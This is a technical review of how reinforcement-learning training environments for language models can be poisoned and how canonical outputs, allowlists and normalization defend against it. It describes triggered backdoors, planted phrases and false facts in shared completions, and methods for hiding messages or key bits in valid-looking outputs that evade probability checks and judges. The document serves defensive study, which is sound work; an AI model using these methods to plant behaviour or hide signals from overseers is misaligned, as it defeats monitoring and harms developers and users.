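# Canonical outputs, minimal edits, allowlists and normalization as defences against poisoned training environments

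## What stays free when a grader checks only part of an answer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and programming exercises. The program compares each answer with a known one or runs it against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely in future. The tasks, the known answers, the checking program and the software underneath it form the training environment. Someone who can alter any of these may be able to teach the model behaviour that its developers never asked for and may not notice, because the check covers only a few features of an answer. Developers can respond by checking more features. They can also reduce what the model is free to vary, which is the idea behind canonical outputs, minimal edits, allowlists and normalization.

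### Verifiable rewards

The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for refining language models after their initial training. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human ratings which outputs people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the older training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which checks whether an output matches the correct answer or satisfies a constraint. The resulting yes-or-no signal is called a verifiable reward. A grader is the program or model that scores completions during training, and it is also called a verifier when it checks correctness by rule. A completion is one full output for a training prompt, including any reasoning text before the answer.

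*One RL to See Them All* (2025), which covers training on visual tasks, describes a typical grader. The grader parses the model's output and the reference answer in the same way, then returns 1 if the normalized answers agree and 0 if they do not. It ignores any reasoning before the answer, so it accepts any reasoning that ends in the right answer. It can also reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form, because it compares answers using hand-written equivalence rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that such rules have trouble with units. For example, a rule-based grader may not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", though they are the same duration.

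### One score for every token

Most of the work discussed here trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model produces a group of completions, and the grader gives each one a reward. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far that completion did better or worse than the others in its group:

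A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of completion i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all rewards in the group. Suppose a model answers a problem twelve times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right completion has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the twelve is right, its advantage rises to about +3.3, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. If all twelve get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, such a group adds almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong.

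A completion consists of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model emits one at a time, and training raises or lowers the probability of each token. The most important step for poisoning is that outcome-only GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage. *ReMaRL* (2026) applies GRPO to a different family of language models and keeps this rule unchanged, so all actions in an output share one advantage. In the example above, a stray remark in the second sentence gets the same +1.73 as the decisive line of algebra.

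Grading only the final answer can reward wrong reasoning even when nobody is attacking. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, took 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model and had each reasoning step judged separately. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, but a single score for the whole response rewards them anyway. In solutions with an incorrect answer, 49.9% of the steps were right, and a single score penalizes them. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the correct option in a physics question about magnets after misreading a pair of facing poles as attracting when the picture showed them repelling. An outcome-only grader would have rewarded the misreading along with the answer.

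Such errors can accumulate over a training run. In the multimodal experiments of *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), outcome-only training raised answer accuracy from 51% to 54%, while a separate measure of reasoning reliability peaked near 51.2% between steps 20 and 30 and had fallen to 47.4% by step 140. These three studies show that the reward controls the reasoning only loosely, but none of them involved an attacker, so claims about deliberate poisoning need separate evidence.

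### From free features to planted ones

An unchecked degree of freedom is a feature of the output that can vary without changing the reward. Phrasing, length and the names of variables in a program are usually free. If the grader checks only the final answer, every intermediate claim is free too.

Leaving a feature unchecked does no harm by itself. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so training pushes a phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong completions up as much as down. In a simplified case, let A_i be the advantage of completion i, and let f_i be 1 if the completion has the feature and 0 if it does not. The average push on the feature is the mean of A_i × f_i over the group, which equals the covariance of feature and reward divided by the standard deviation of the reward. (Real training adds corrections for length and limits on the size of each step.) A feature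 that the grader never checks will therefore spread if it correlates with reward. This correlation can arise by chance for a while, or an attacker can create it deliberately.

A poison is anything an attacker plants in prompts, reference answers, completions, graders or dependencies to teach a model unwanted behaviour. The behaviour may appear in every output, or only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. With a trigger, the model appears normal in ordinary testing.

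### Where an attacker may have control

There are five places to consider, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Many developers train on public prompt collections that anyone can contribute to. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on several model families by altering only the prompts, in less than 2% of the training set, and leaving the rule-based grader untouched. The trained models behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and then their safety performance fell by an average of 73%. Performance on the training tasks hardly changed. The harmful text accompanied a correct answer, and the grader checked only the answer.

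Reference answers are the second place. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answers that were either accidental or added for the experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong answers scored 8 to 10% lower on maths benchmarks than one trained on clean data. They also checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 372 of them (62%). An attacker could choose wrong answers that teach something specific, though this is an inference from these results. The high error rate suggests that a few malicious entries could hide among the many honest mistakes.

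In some systems, several parties share the work of generating completions, so the completions come from outside. The evidence for these systems is direct, and the next part describes it in detail.

Attackers can also target the grader. Guo and colleagues describe earlier attacks on learned reward models that tampered with their preference data, so that a particular word caused harmful behaviour or a trigger made outputs much longer. A rule-based grader doesn't learn from preference data, but its rules can still be badly written. Zhu and Kang simulated one that checked only whether the response put its answer in the required box, and training with it gave results about as poor as training on wrong answers.

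The last item is dependencies, the outside packages that a training environment or a submitted program loads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the usual routes of attack: packages whose names resemble popular ones, hijacked maintainer accounts, and malicious updates to legitimate software. The survey covers agents in use, but the same routes probably apply to reinforcement learning, because a grader that runs submitted code also loads whatever that code imports.

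### Four planted behaviours in decentralised GRPO

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this question. It uses decentralised GRPO, in which each participant keeps a model, generates completions, shares them as plain text and trains on the pool. The participants may all answer the same prompts or each choose their own. In both cases, they train their models on each other's completions as if each model had produced them itself.

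In the main experiments, one of the four participants was malicious. The honest participants trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on school-level maths problems or on maths problems to be solved in Python, with 32 prompts per batch and 12 completions per prompt. The attacker could only contribute completions with correct answers and something extra in the part that the grader ignored. It could not tamper with the grader, the reward or anyone's model.

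That extra was one of four things: a fixed, irrelevant phrase in the reasoning, needlessly long reasoning, the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, or an import of the attacker's own code library. In the most successful cases, the attacks had reached more than 60% of the honest models' completions within 20 iterations and 100% within 50. The measure of success depends on the behaviour. For the phrase, it is the share of the honest models' completions that contain it. Overlong reasoning has no such rate, so Blagoev and colleagues tracked output length instead, under a cap of 1,024 tokens for prompt and answer together.

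The false-sum attack counted as a success only if the result was exactly five. Early in training, the honest models produced other wrong sums, such as two plus two making three, which counted as failed attacks even though a developer wouldn't want them either. The import attack succeeded only when a model used the attacker's library correctly. Often a model loaded the library and then solved the problem without it, or called a function that the library did not contain. With larger models of 3 billion parameters, attack success generally passed 50% after 20 iterations, but the import attack did as poorly as before.

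| Planted behaviour | Measure of success | Probability check alone | Judge model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase in the reasoning | Share of honest completions containing it | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Overlong reasoning | Length of honest completions | No benefit | Did not stop it |
| False sum in the reasoning | Share with two and two making exactly five | Did not stop it | Spread until about iteration 50, then faded |
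| Import of the attacker's library | Share making working use of the library | Stopped it | Stopped it |

The planted behaviour sometimes hurt an honest model's performance once the model had picked it up. The attacker's completions contained both a false sum for two and two and a correct final answer. A model that had learned the false sum used it in its own calculations, and its accuracy fell on just those questions where two and two would naturally come up. Honest rewards also fell markedly during the import attack and slightly during the phrase attack, though Blagoev and colleagues could not determine why. A developer watching the reward might therefore have noticed something wrong during at least these two attacks.

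The phrase attack failed at very low malicious participation when all participants answered the same prompts. The false-sum attack lost little when the attacker answered its own prompts, because every completion in the group was then the attacker's. The attacks also took longer to succeed against better models, as expected from the advantage formula. In a group of twelve completions, three of them poisoned and correct, the average push on the planted feature is about 0.43 if the nine honest ones are all wrong. It falls to about 0.14 if six of the nine are right, because most of the honest completions are then correct too.

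Withholding the reference answers from participants did little to weaken the attacks that Blagoev and colleagues repeated this way. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, a common addition to GRPO, gave minimal protection and made ordinary learning worse.

The first of the two proper defences is the probability check. If all participants hold identical models, each can run an incoming completion through its own copy and check that every token was among the fifty most likely at its position, since honest participants sampled only from those fifty. Irrelevant phrases and unfamiliar imports fail this test. Overlong reasoning passes because the attacker generated it with the shared model. The false sum also passes, probably because "5" is plausible enough after "2+2=" to rank among the top fifty. Blagoev and colleagues suggest closing this gap with bitwise reproducible generation,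 which would let others regenerate an output exactly, but they did not build it. If participants train different models, an unlikely token is not evidence of malice, so the check is useless.

The second defence is a judge model, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters that cancels the reward if it finds irrelevant or faulty material in a completion. On a set of 100 poisoned completions for each behaviour, judged four times, it accepted 3.75% of those with the phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum. It also accepted only 74.75% of honest, high-quality solutions, so about a quarter went unrewarded. When the same judge did not write out its reasoning before its verdict, it accepted 86% of the completions with the phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37%, often because it never mentioned the phrase. When the models in training had to do the judging themselves, they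 ended up approving everything, because the reward did not favour correct rejections.

In the abstract of their study (Findings of ACL, July 2026), Blagoev and colleagues report preventing every attack except overlong reasoning. For the false sum, that is true only if we ignore the first fifty iterations under the judge. A run that ended early would have kept the false sum.

### Checking more or allowing less

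The judge model is one example of adding a checker. Xie and colleagues also add one, a judge that scores individual reasoning steps against a list of criteria, and each score applies only to that step's tokens. On a hard mathematics competition, this raised the share of solutions with a right answer and sound steps throughout from 34.5% to 46.7%. However, an added checker also misses some errors, and a model can learn to produce whatever the checker rewards. Xie and colleagues found that under an earlier scheme, which rewarded visible effort such as re-checking, 48.1% of outputs fell into loops of self-correction. Blagoev and colleagues concede that an attacker might tailor completions to the judge, which they did not test.

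Narrowing the output changes a different term of the same formula. A checker changes the reward in the hope that planted features will no longer correlate with success, while a constraint on the output stops those features from varying. If no completion can contain the attacker's phrase, or if every completion must have the same form at that point, the covariance between feature and reward is zero whatever the grader does. This is inferred from the formula, and the decentralised experiments did not test it. The closest proposal in that work is that developers set a sensible token limit for each task to curb overlong reasoning. The inference also assumes that the constraint applies to the text the model learns from, and the constraint does not prevent false statements in a permitted form.

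There are four main ways to narrow what stays free in an answer. A required answer format prescribes the fields of a completion and what each may hold. In their maths prompts, though, Blagoev and colleagues already asked for separate reasoning and answer fields, and the phrase went into the reasoning. For tasks that repair existing code, a minimal-edit rule requires the smallest change that does the job, which leaves little room for unrelated lines. An allowlist names the only packages, functions or operations that an output may use, which would rule out the attacker's library unless it was on the list. Normalization uses a program, the normalizer, to replace each output with a canonical form, the single agreed representative of all outputs that count as equivalent. This removes differences of spelling, layout or order before grading.

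## How does a constraint remove a hidden signal, and where must it be applied?

Narrowing the set of acceptable outputs leaves an attacker fewer outputs in which to hide a message, and it can stop a grader from rewarding features unrelated to the task. A small formal model makes both effects precise and shows why the same normalizer can block an attack at one point in the training pipeline and do nothing at another. Researchers have tested parts of this model, mostly for purposes other than security, so its consequences for poisoning are inferences unless the text gives a measurement.

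### Counting the room for a message

If the grader accepts N different outputs for a prompt, someone who can choose freely among them can encode a message in the choice, provided the reader knows the code. One output can hide at most log2 N bits this way.

Suppose a correct program has twenty local variables, and each could have either of two sensible names. The program then has 2^20 versions, about a million, so the choice of names can carry 20 bits. Free text can carry far more. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it can carry up to 17 bits at every position the grader ignores. These figures are upper limits, because the names carry little information if the model nearly always picks the same ones.

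A normalizer C puts two outputs in the same class if it maps them to the same canonical form. If C renames local variables in order of appearance, the million versions of the program become one, and the 20 bits disappear from the normalized text. The choice between canonical forms, such as between two algorithms that both pass the tests, can still carry a signal.

### Why the reward ignores the choice within a class

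Suppose now that the grader sees only the normalized output, so that a completion y earns the reward V(x, C(y)). Treat the model as a policy, which means a probability distribution π(y | x) over completions. Any policy splits into two factors:

π(y | x) = ρ(c | x) × κ(y | c, x), where c = C(y)

The factor ρ is the probability that the output falls into class c. The factor κ is the probability that, within this class, the output takes the exact form y. The expected reward is then

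J = Σ_c ρ(c | x) V(x, c) × Σ_{y in c} κ(y | c, x) = Σ_c ρ(c | x) V(x, c)

The inner sum equals 1 because κ is a probability distribution, so κ drops out. The expected reward is therefore the same whether the model always or never writes the attacker's preferred variant of a correct program. A grader restricted to canonical forms cannot reward one variant over another, even if the attacker wrote the grader.

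The same holds for the training signal. Training follows the gradient of log π(y | x), weighted by the advantage. This gradient is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, log ρ + log κ. When the model samples its own completions, the gradient of log κ averages to zero within each class, because all members earn the same reward and their probabilities must sum to 1. The simplest form of GRPO keeps this property because its advantages depend only on the rewards in the group.

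Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Marginal Policy Gradients*, proved a general version for control problems in which the environment responds only to some function of the chosen action. In one of their tasks, an agent crosses a platform by choosing a pair of numbers, and the environment uses only the pair's direction, not its magnitude. The gradient computed from the direction alone has the same average as the gradient computed from the raw pair, but is less noisy. Using the direction alone roughly halved the variance in this task, both at the start of training and after the model had converged.

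A common detail of GRPO weakens the result for text. The formula that Blagoev and colleagues use divides each completion's contribution by its length. Short correct variants therefore get a larger push per token than long ones, and long wrong answers get a milder penalty per token than short ones. Length affects the update even if the normalizer discards whatever made the output long.

### Where the guarantee fails

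An effect that averages to zero across training runs can still be large in a single run. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, used GRPO to train a toy policy with twenty possible outputs, three of them correct and equally rewarded. When the three started at equal probability, the policy concentrated on one of them in all five runs. Which one was arbitrary, with one output favoured in three runs and the other two in one run each. When the three started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy concentrated on the initially most probable one in every run.

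The cause is a feedback loop. A group of K samples contains on average K × π(y) copies of output y, and every correct copy gets the same advantage A⁺, so common outputs receive more pushes than rare ones. For two correct outputs y1 and y2, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio per step is

η × A⁺ × K × (π(y1) − π(y2))

where η is the learning rate. The gap widens, which makes the next step larger. Once an output's probability is far below 1/K, the model hardly ever samples it, and it has little chance of recovering.

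An attacker may be able to exploit this drift without touching the reward, by making one variant more likely beforehand, for example through earlier training data. Ordinary training would then amplify that preference. Lochab and colleagues did not study attackers, and their toy example with twenty outputs is much simpler than a language model. But the conditions for such drift are common. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that most updates in standard training go to problems the model has already solved at least once in the current group. These updates add little to what the model can solve, but they keep sharpening its existing preferences.

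Shared parameters are another source of failure. The reward puts no pressure on κ, but the same parameters determine both ρ and κ, so training that changes ρ also changes κ. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) give the size of this side effect in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. If U_i and U_j are the gradients of the log-probabilities of completions i and j, training on j with advantage A_j changes the log-probability of i by about η × A_j × (U_i · U_j). They computed these products for correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. Among solutions to the same problem, those that used the same method reinforced each other much more than those that used different methods, which were weakly or negatively linked.

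The comparison covered only solutions to the same problem, so any claim about different tasks is an extrapolation. If the effect also holds across tasks, a layout that a poisoned grader rewards in one environment could spread to environments where a normalizer protects the grader. A developer would then need to normalize every task that the attacker can reach.

The guarantee fails most directly when someone else writes the completions. The averaging argument requires the model to draw each variant from its own κ. If an outsider draws them from a different distribution κ′, the gradient of log κ no longer averages to zero. For completions with a positive advantage, each update becomes ordinary imitation and moves κ towards κ′.

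The importance ratio is a standard correction for samples from another source. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) defines it as the current policy's probability for a token divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. An accurate ratio would remove nearly all of a handwritten phrase's influence on training, because the attacker wrote it with certainty and the learner would almost never produce it. In the decentralised experiments, however, the learner treats incoming completions as its own, so it uses its own probability in the denominator as well and the ratio is 1. Correcting this would require attackers to report their true probabilities, which they have no reason to do.

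### A grader that pays for layout

Suppose two of four correct completions use a certain layout, and a poisoned grader adds 0.1 to their reward. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right and two wrong. If a normalizer removes the layout before the grader sees the text, all four rewards are equal and the advantages are zero.

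(These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) does. Some authors divide by the group size minus one, which gives ±0.87.)

The size of the bonus hardly matters. A bonus of 0.001 would produce the same advantages as a larger one, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that most implementations add to the denominator. In a worked example from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), one of eight completions has a slightly higher reward than the other seven. It gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same values as if it were the only right answer.

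The bonus has much less influence when the group also contains wrong answers. With rewards of 1.1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00, so the favoured layout gains only a little over the plain one. A small bonus therefore has the most influence on prompts that the model always gets right. Without the bonus, groups from these prompts would provide no training signal, and they become more frequent as the model improves.

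Developers could also stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and diversity of outputs when a learned reward model gave noisy scores. In the example, this change would shrink the advantages from ±1 to ±0.05, which would weaken the attack but not stop it.

Normalization removes the bonus only if it happens outside the attacker's control and the grader cannot read the raw text some other way, such as through a log file or a shared directory. Even then, the grader can still reward one canonical form over another, such as programs that use a particular algorithm.

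### A phrase inside a correct completion

Suppose an uncompromised grader gives four completions rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and an attacker has put a phrase into one of the correct ones. The normalizer deletes the phrase before grading. The rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct completion has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. The trainer applies these advantages to the raw tokens, so every token of the phrase receives +0.58, and the model learns the phrase even though it was removed before grading.

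If the phrase were equally likely to appear in any of the four completions, its average credit would be ¾ × 0.58 − ¼ × 1.73, which is zero. The attacker avoids this by using the phrase only in correct completions.

An attacker who writes a whole group can reinforce the planted text even more strongly. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that the combined push toward this text is greatest when about half of the completions contain it. They suggest filling the other half with gibberish that scores zero, which raises the advantage of each poisoned completion to +1.

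Normalizing text before grading may even help the attacker if the model trains on the raw outputs. A strict grader that rejects any answer with extra text would give the poisoned completion no reward. If a normalizer removes the extra text first, the same completion earns full reward. More raw outputs therefore succeed, which leaves more room for planted text.

### Four places to apply the constraint

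A developer can mask tokens at generation, reject non-canonical outputs, normalize outputs before grading, or normalize text on its way to the trainer or a user. The table below applies the model to each option. It covers only variation that the rule can remove, and its entries are deductions, not experimental results. Training is on-policy when a model learns from text sampled from its own current distribution.

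| Placement | Grader that pays for form | Text planted in outside completions | Message hidden in delivered answers | On-policy for the model's own completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking at generation | Stops it | Does not stop it | Stops it if the mask stays on after training | Yes, if the trainer uses the same mask |
| Rejecting non-canonical outputs | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the check stays on after training | Yes |
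| Normalizing before grading | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Yes |
| Normalizing the training text | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it | No |
| Normalizing the delivered text | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it | Not applicable |

**Masking at generation** uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a stated rule. The model cannot produce the forbidden variants, so a poisoned grader cannot reward them. The trainer must compute probabilities with the same mask, because blocking some tokens raises the probability of the rest. Software must also be able to check the rule on an unfinished output, which is possible for "imports in alphabetical order" but not for "the shortest program that does the job".

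Masking fails against outside completions because the mask runs on the machine that generates the text, and an attacker can leave it off. The probability check in the decentralised experiments resembles a mask applied when the text arrives, because the receiver tests whether its own model could have sampled each token.

**Rejecting non-canonical outputs** means accepting an output y only if it is already in its canonical form, C(y). The test works on any text, whoever wrote it, and leaves accepted text unchanged. If rejected outputs score zero, the model also learns to write the canonical form. Training would probably have concentrated the model's outputs on one variant anyway, as in the toy experiment of Lochab and colleagues, but this rule lets the developer choose the variant.

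Attackers can exploit the scoring of rejected outputs as zero when outsiders contribute completions. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that adding zero-reward samples to a group of correct answers gives the correct ones a positive advantage, which grows with the number of zeros. An attacker could therefore submit some completions designed to be rejected, to increase the credit for the others. Discarding rejected outputs before computing advantages stops them from having this effect, but the attacker can still add zeros by submitting wrong answers in canonical form.

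Rejection can also waste prompts early in training. If the model writes the canonical form 10% of the time, a group of twelve outputs has a 28% chance of containing no acceptable one, and the model then learns nothing from that prompt. Developers could reduce this waste by first training the model on examples of the required form.

**Normalizing before grading** is the least intrusive choice, because the model can write as it likes and no correct answer fails over its form. In the two examples, it stops a grader from rewarding layout but does nothing about text that the model learns from directly.

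**Normalizing the training text** would remove the phrase in the second example before the model could learn it. It would also keep a rewarded layout out of the training data, though a poisoned grader that still receives the raw text can score some completions higher than others at random. The problem is that the model would then train on text it did not sample.

Suppose a class of equivalent answers has a probability of 10%, and its canonical form has a probability of 1%. The model produces some member of the class in one attempt out of ten, and the trainer receives the canonical form each time. The training data therefore contain the canonical form ten times as often as the model would write it. The update contains the correct gradient for ρ plus an extra term, the gradient of log κ for the canonical form.

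If the advantage is positive, this extra term trains the model to write canonically, which the developer may welcome. If it is negative, the term lowers the probability of a text that the model already rarely writes, and repeated updates of this kind can distort other outputs through the shared parameters. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) addresses a related problem with a filter that excludes sequences with negative advantages when the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled them. A similar filter might help with normalized text, but this is untested.

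Eisenach and colleagues note the same difficulty in control tasks, where updating on a clipped action instead of the sampled one is off-policy. They train on the probability of the whole class, ρ(c | x) in the notation above. For a single number clipped to an interval, this takes one integral. For a program, it would take a sum over every text with the same canonical form, which is infeasible except for tiny classes, such as the one containing "B", "b" and "(B)".

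*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that converting sampled tokens to text and back may produce different tokens, even when the text is identical, because a word can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Several training systems are designed to avoid this problem. *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes the original token numbers through the whole pipeline, *T1* (2026) keeps re-encoded text out of the training stream, and *Polar* (2026) trains only on tokens that the model itself sampled. A normalizer changes the text as well as the tokens, so it conflicts with the practice of keeping the original tokens.

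The objection is much weaker for outside completions, which were never on-policy. It seems reasonable to normalize those and leave the model's own completions as they are.

If a normalizer only deletes text, the trainer can compromise by keeping the original tokens and excluding from the loss those the normalizer would delete. The phrase in the example then gets zero credit instead of +0.58. Huang and colleagues already exclude hints that a separate model adds to their prompts. Blagoev and colleagues consider a reward for every token the ideal defence, but impractical because it needs a judge that has already mastered the task. A deletion rule would achieve a small part of what such a reward does, without a judge. It would not help with renamed variables or reordered lines, where the same tokens carry both the harmful choice and the useful content.

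Normalizing the delivered text protects its recipients, including any other model trained on it. The model that wrote the text keeps whatever behaviors it learned, and they reappear if someone turns the normalizer off.

### No normalizer recognizes every equivalent program

No normalizer for a general programming language can give two programs the same canonical form exactly when they behave the same on every input. For any program P and input w, let Q be a program that runs P on w without showing the result and then prints 0, and let Z be a program that only prints 0. Q and Z are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops on w, so checking whether they have the same canonical form would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

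Any normalizer that always finishes must therefore keep some equivalent programs apart or merge some that behave differently. Keeping equivalent programs apart leaves an attacker some choice among them. Merging different programs is more dangerous, because a harmful program can then share a canonical form with a harmless one. For example, a normalizer that treated all programs with the same test results as equal would merge a clean program with one that misbehaves on an untested input.

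Complete normalizers exist for narrower kinds of output. For example, a normalizer can reduce a fraction to lowest terms, or replace a logical formula with its truth table if the list of variables is fixed. This is a reason to ask for such outputs where the task allows. For general code, a developer can still remove the variants that an attacker is known to use, but an attacker who can read the rules can look for a variant the rules don't cover.

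### Small leaks over a large dataset

Any variation that remains can leak information in every sample, and these leaks add up. If each output leaks 0.01 bit, a dataset of 50,000 outputs can carry up to 500 bits, enough for about sixty characters of plain text or a 256-bit encryption key. To reach this limit, the sender would need an efficient code and the reader would need the whole dataset.

Suppose a sender can influence a choice between two equivalent spellings, but only enough to get the intended one 56% of the time. That choice carries only about 0.01 bit. If the sender always favoured the same spelling, a developer who counted both across the dataset would find roughly 28,000 of one and 22,000 of the other, a split far too uneven to be due to chance. But a sender with a secret key can vary the favoured spelling from sample to sample so that the totals come out even. The developer would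 then see nothing unusual, and anyone with the key could still read the message.

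## What did cryptography and network security learn from removing choice?

Cryptographers have studied hidden messages in valid-looking outputs since the 1980s, and network engineers have rewritten traffic to remove ambiguity since about 2001. Their proofs and experience concern signatures, ciphertexts and packets, not the training of language models, so applying them to poisoned training is an inference.

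### Two valid ciphertexts for one message

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) reviews the prisoners' problem, which Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells may write to each other only if the warden can read every message. The warden agrees because he hopes to deceive them with a forged message, so the prisoners insist on authenticating what they send. The authentication lets them hide escape plans in the messages the warden reads. Simmons called this hidden route a subliminal channel.

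The practical case came from plans to verify a ban on nuclear tests. A host country would let encrypted reports leave its territory only if it could decrypt them and confirm that they contained nothing unexpected. Suppose each report has 48 bits, followed by 16 zeros that show it is genuine. A forger who picks a 64-bit ciphertext at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing those zeros. Now suppose each report secretly has two valid ciphertexts. The host decrypts either one and finds the report it expected, but an informed receiver learns one extra bit from which of the two arrived. Because there are now twice as many valid ciphertexts, the forger's chance doubles to 1 in 32,768, so hiding one bit reduces authentication by one bit.

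Digital signatures can have even more spare room. A signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check. In the ElGamal scheme, a prime p, a base w and the public key k = w^u mod p are public, while u is secret ("mod p" means the remainder after division by p). To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, computes x = w^r mod p, and solves

m = u·x + r·y mod (p − 1)

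for y. The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can check that w^m and k^x · x^y leave the same remainder. Many values of r work, so each message has many valid signatures. Simmons showed that the signer can use a hidden message as r. A receiver who knows u recovers it by solving the same equation for r.

A toy example has p = 11, w = 2 and u = 3, so k = 8. To sign the message 4 while hiding the number 7, the signer computes x = 7 and y = 9. Both sides of the public check equal 5, so the signature is valid. The accomplice solves 4 = 3·7 + r·9 mod 10 and gets the hidden number, r = 7. With realistic numbers, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. However, the accomplice needs the signing key, and could also use it to forge signatures.

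Such channels still exist in current standards. *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding* (Idrassi, 2026) describes one in a recent United States signature standard, again for a receiver with secret key material.

A signing program can't leak secrets through its choice of signature if every message has exactly one valid signature. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi proved in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (2015) that such schemes remain unforgeable even if an attacker repeatedly replaces the signing program, provided that every signature still passes the public check. They also showed that in a broad class of schemes, a single random bit per signature is enough for a replaced program to leak the signing key without the key's owner noticing.

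A signature scheme can be deterministic without having unique signatures. In EdDSA, a widely used scheme, the honest signer computes a value r from the message and a secret, so it always produces the same signature for the same message. The verifier doesn't have the secret, so it cannot check whether the signer followed this rule, and it accepts signatures made with other values of r. *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures* (Hartl, Annessi and Zseby, 2018) examines the channels this creates. Similarly, a language model that always emits its most probable token has fixed honest outputs, but this constrains an attacker only if someone recomputes them.

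### Subverted encryption

In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) asked what happens if an attacker replaces a user's encryption program with one that leaks the user's key through ciphertexts that look normal. Most encryption schemes make this easy because they use a fresh random value for each message, and nobody can check afterwards that the value was random.

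In the simplest attack, the program encrypts the user's key under the attacker's key and uses the result as the "random" value. The attacker can then recover the whole key from one message. A second version leaks one randomly chosen bit of the key and its position in each message. For a 128-bit key, the attacker needs about 620 messages to collect every bit.

A third attack works even if the random value never appears in the ciphertext. The program chooses its random value so that a keyed function of the ciphertext, which only the attacker can compute, equals the next bit of the user's key. About half of all random values qualify. After 128 messages the attacker has the whole key, and the ciphertexts look ordinary to everyone else, including the user. Seven bits of randomness per message are enough, because they give 128 possible random values and the chance that none of them qualifies is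 only 2^−128.

Someone who contributes completions to a shared training run could do the same by sampling from the honest model until the keyed function gives the desired bit, which would take two attempts per bit on average. Each completion would be a genuine sample, so checking token probabilities would reveal nothing wrong. But a model trained on these completions probably couldn't learn the pattern, because it looks random without the key, so the technique is better suited to smuggling information out than to planting a behaviour.

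### Why unique ciphertexts leak nothing

Bellare and colleagues then proved that, under certain assumptions, schemes with unique ciphertexts resist every such replacement. A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for any key, message and state of the receiver, at most one ciphertext decrypts to that message. The attacker sees only ciphertexts and succeeds by telling which program produced them. If the attacker guesses correctly with probability P, its advantage is 2P − 1, which is 0 for pure guessing.

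The argument compares the honest program with its replacement on the same key and messages. The honest ciphertext for the first message decrypts to that message, and by assumption so does the replacement's. Only one ciphertext can decrypt to that message, so the two are identical. The receiver therefore ends up in the same state in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every later message. Since the attacker sees the same ciphertexts whichever program is running, the attacker's advantage is exactly 0, regardless of computing power and even though the replacement knows the user's key.

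The corresponding claim for training is that if a grader accepts exactly one completion for a prompt, an attacker's accepted completion must be the same as an honest one. This is the N = 1 case in the formal model of accepted outputs. Very few language tasks can be graded this way, though a multiple-choice answer without reasoning text comes close.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The replacement's ciphertexts must always decrypt correctly, without a single exception.
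- The receiver must run the genuine decryption program. Armour and Poettering, in *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, later introduced attacks that subvert decryption instead.
- The attacker must learn nothing from timing. A replaced program could leak the key through small delays between ciphertexts, which Bellare and colleagues leave outside their model.
- The result covers encryption alone. Other parts of the same protocol may still send random numbers, for example when two parties agree on a key.

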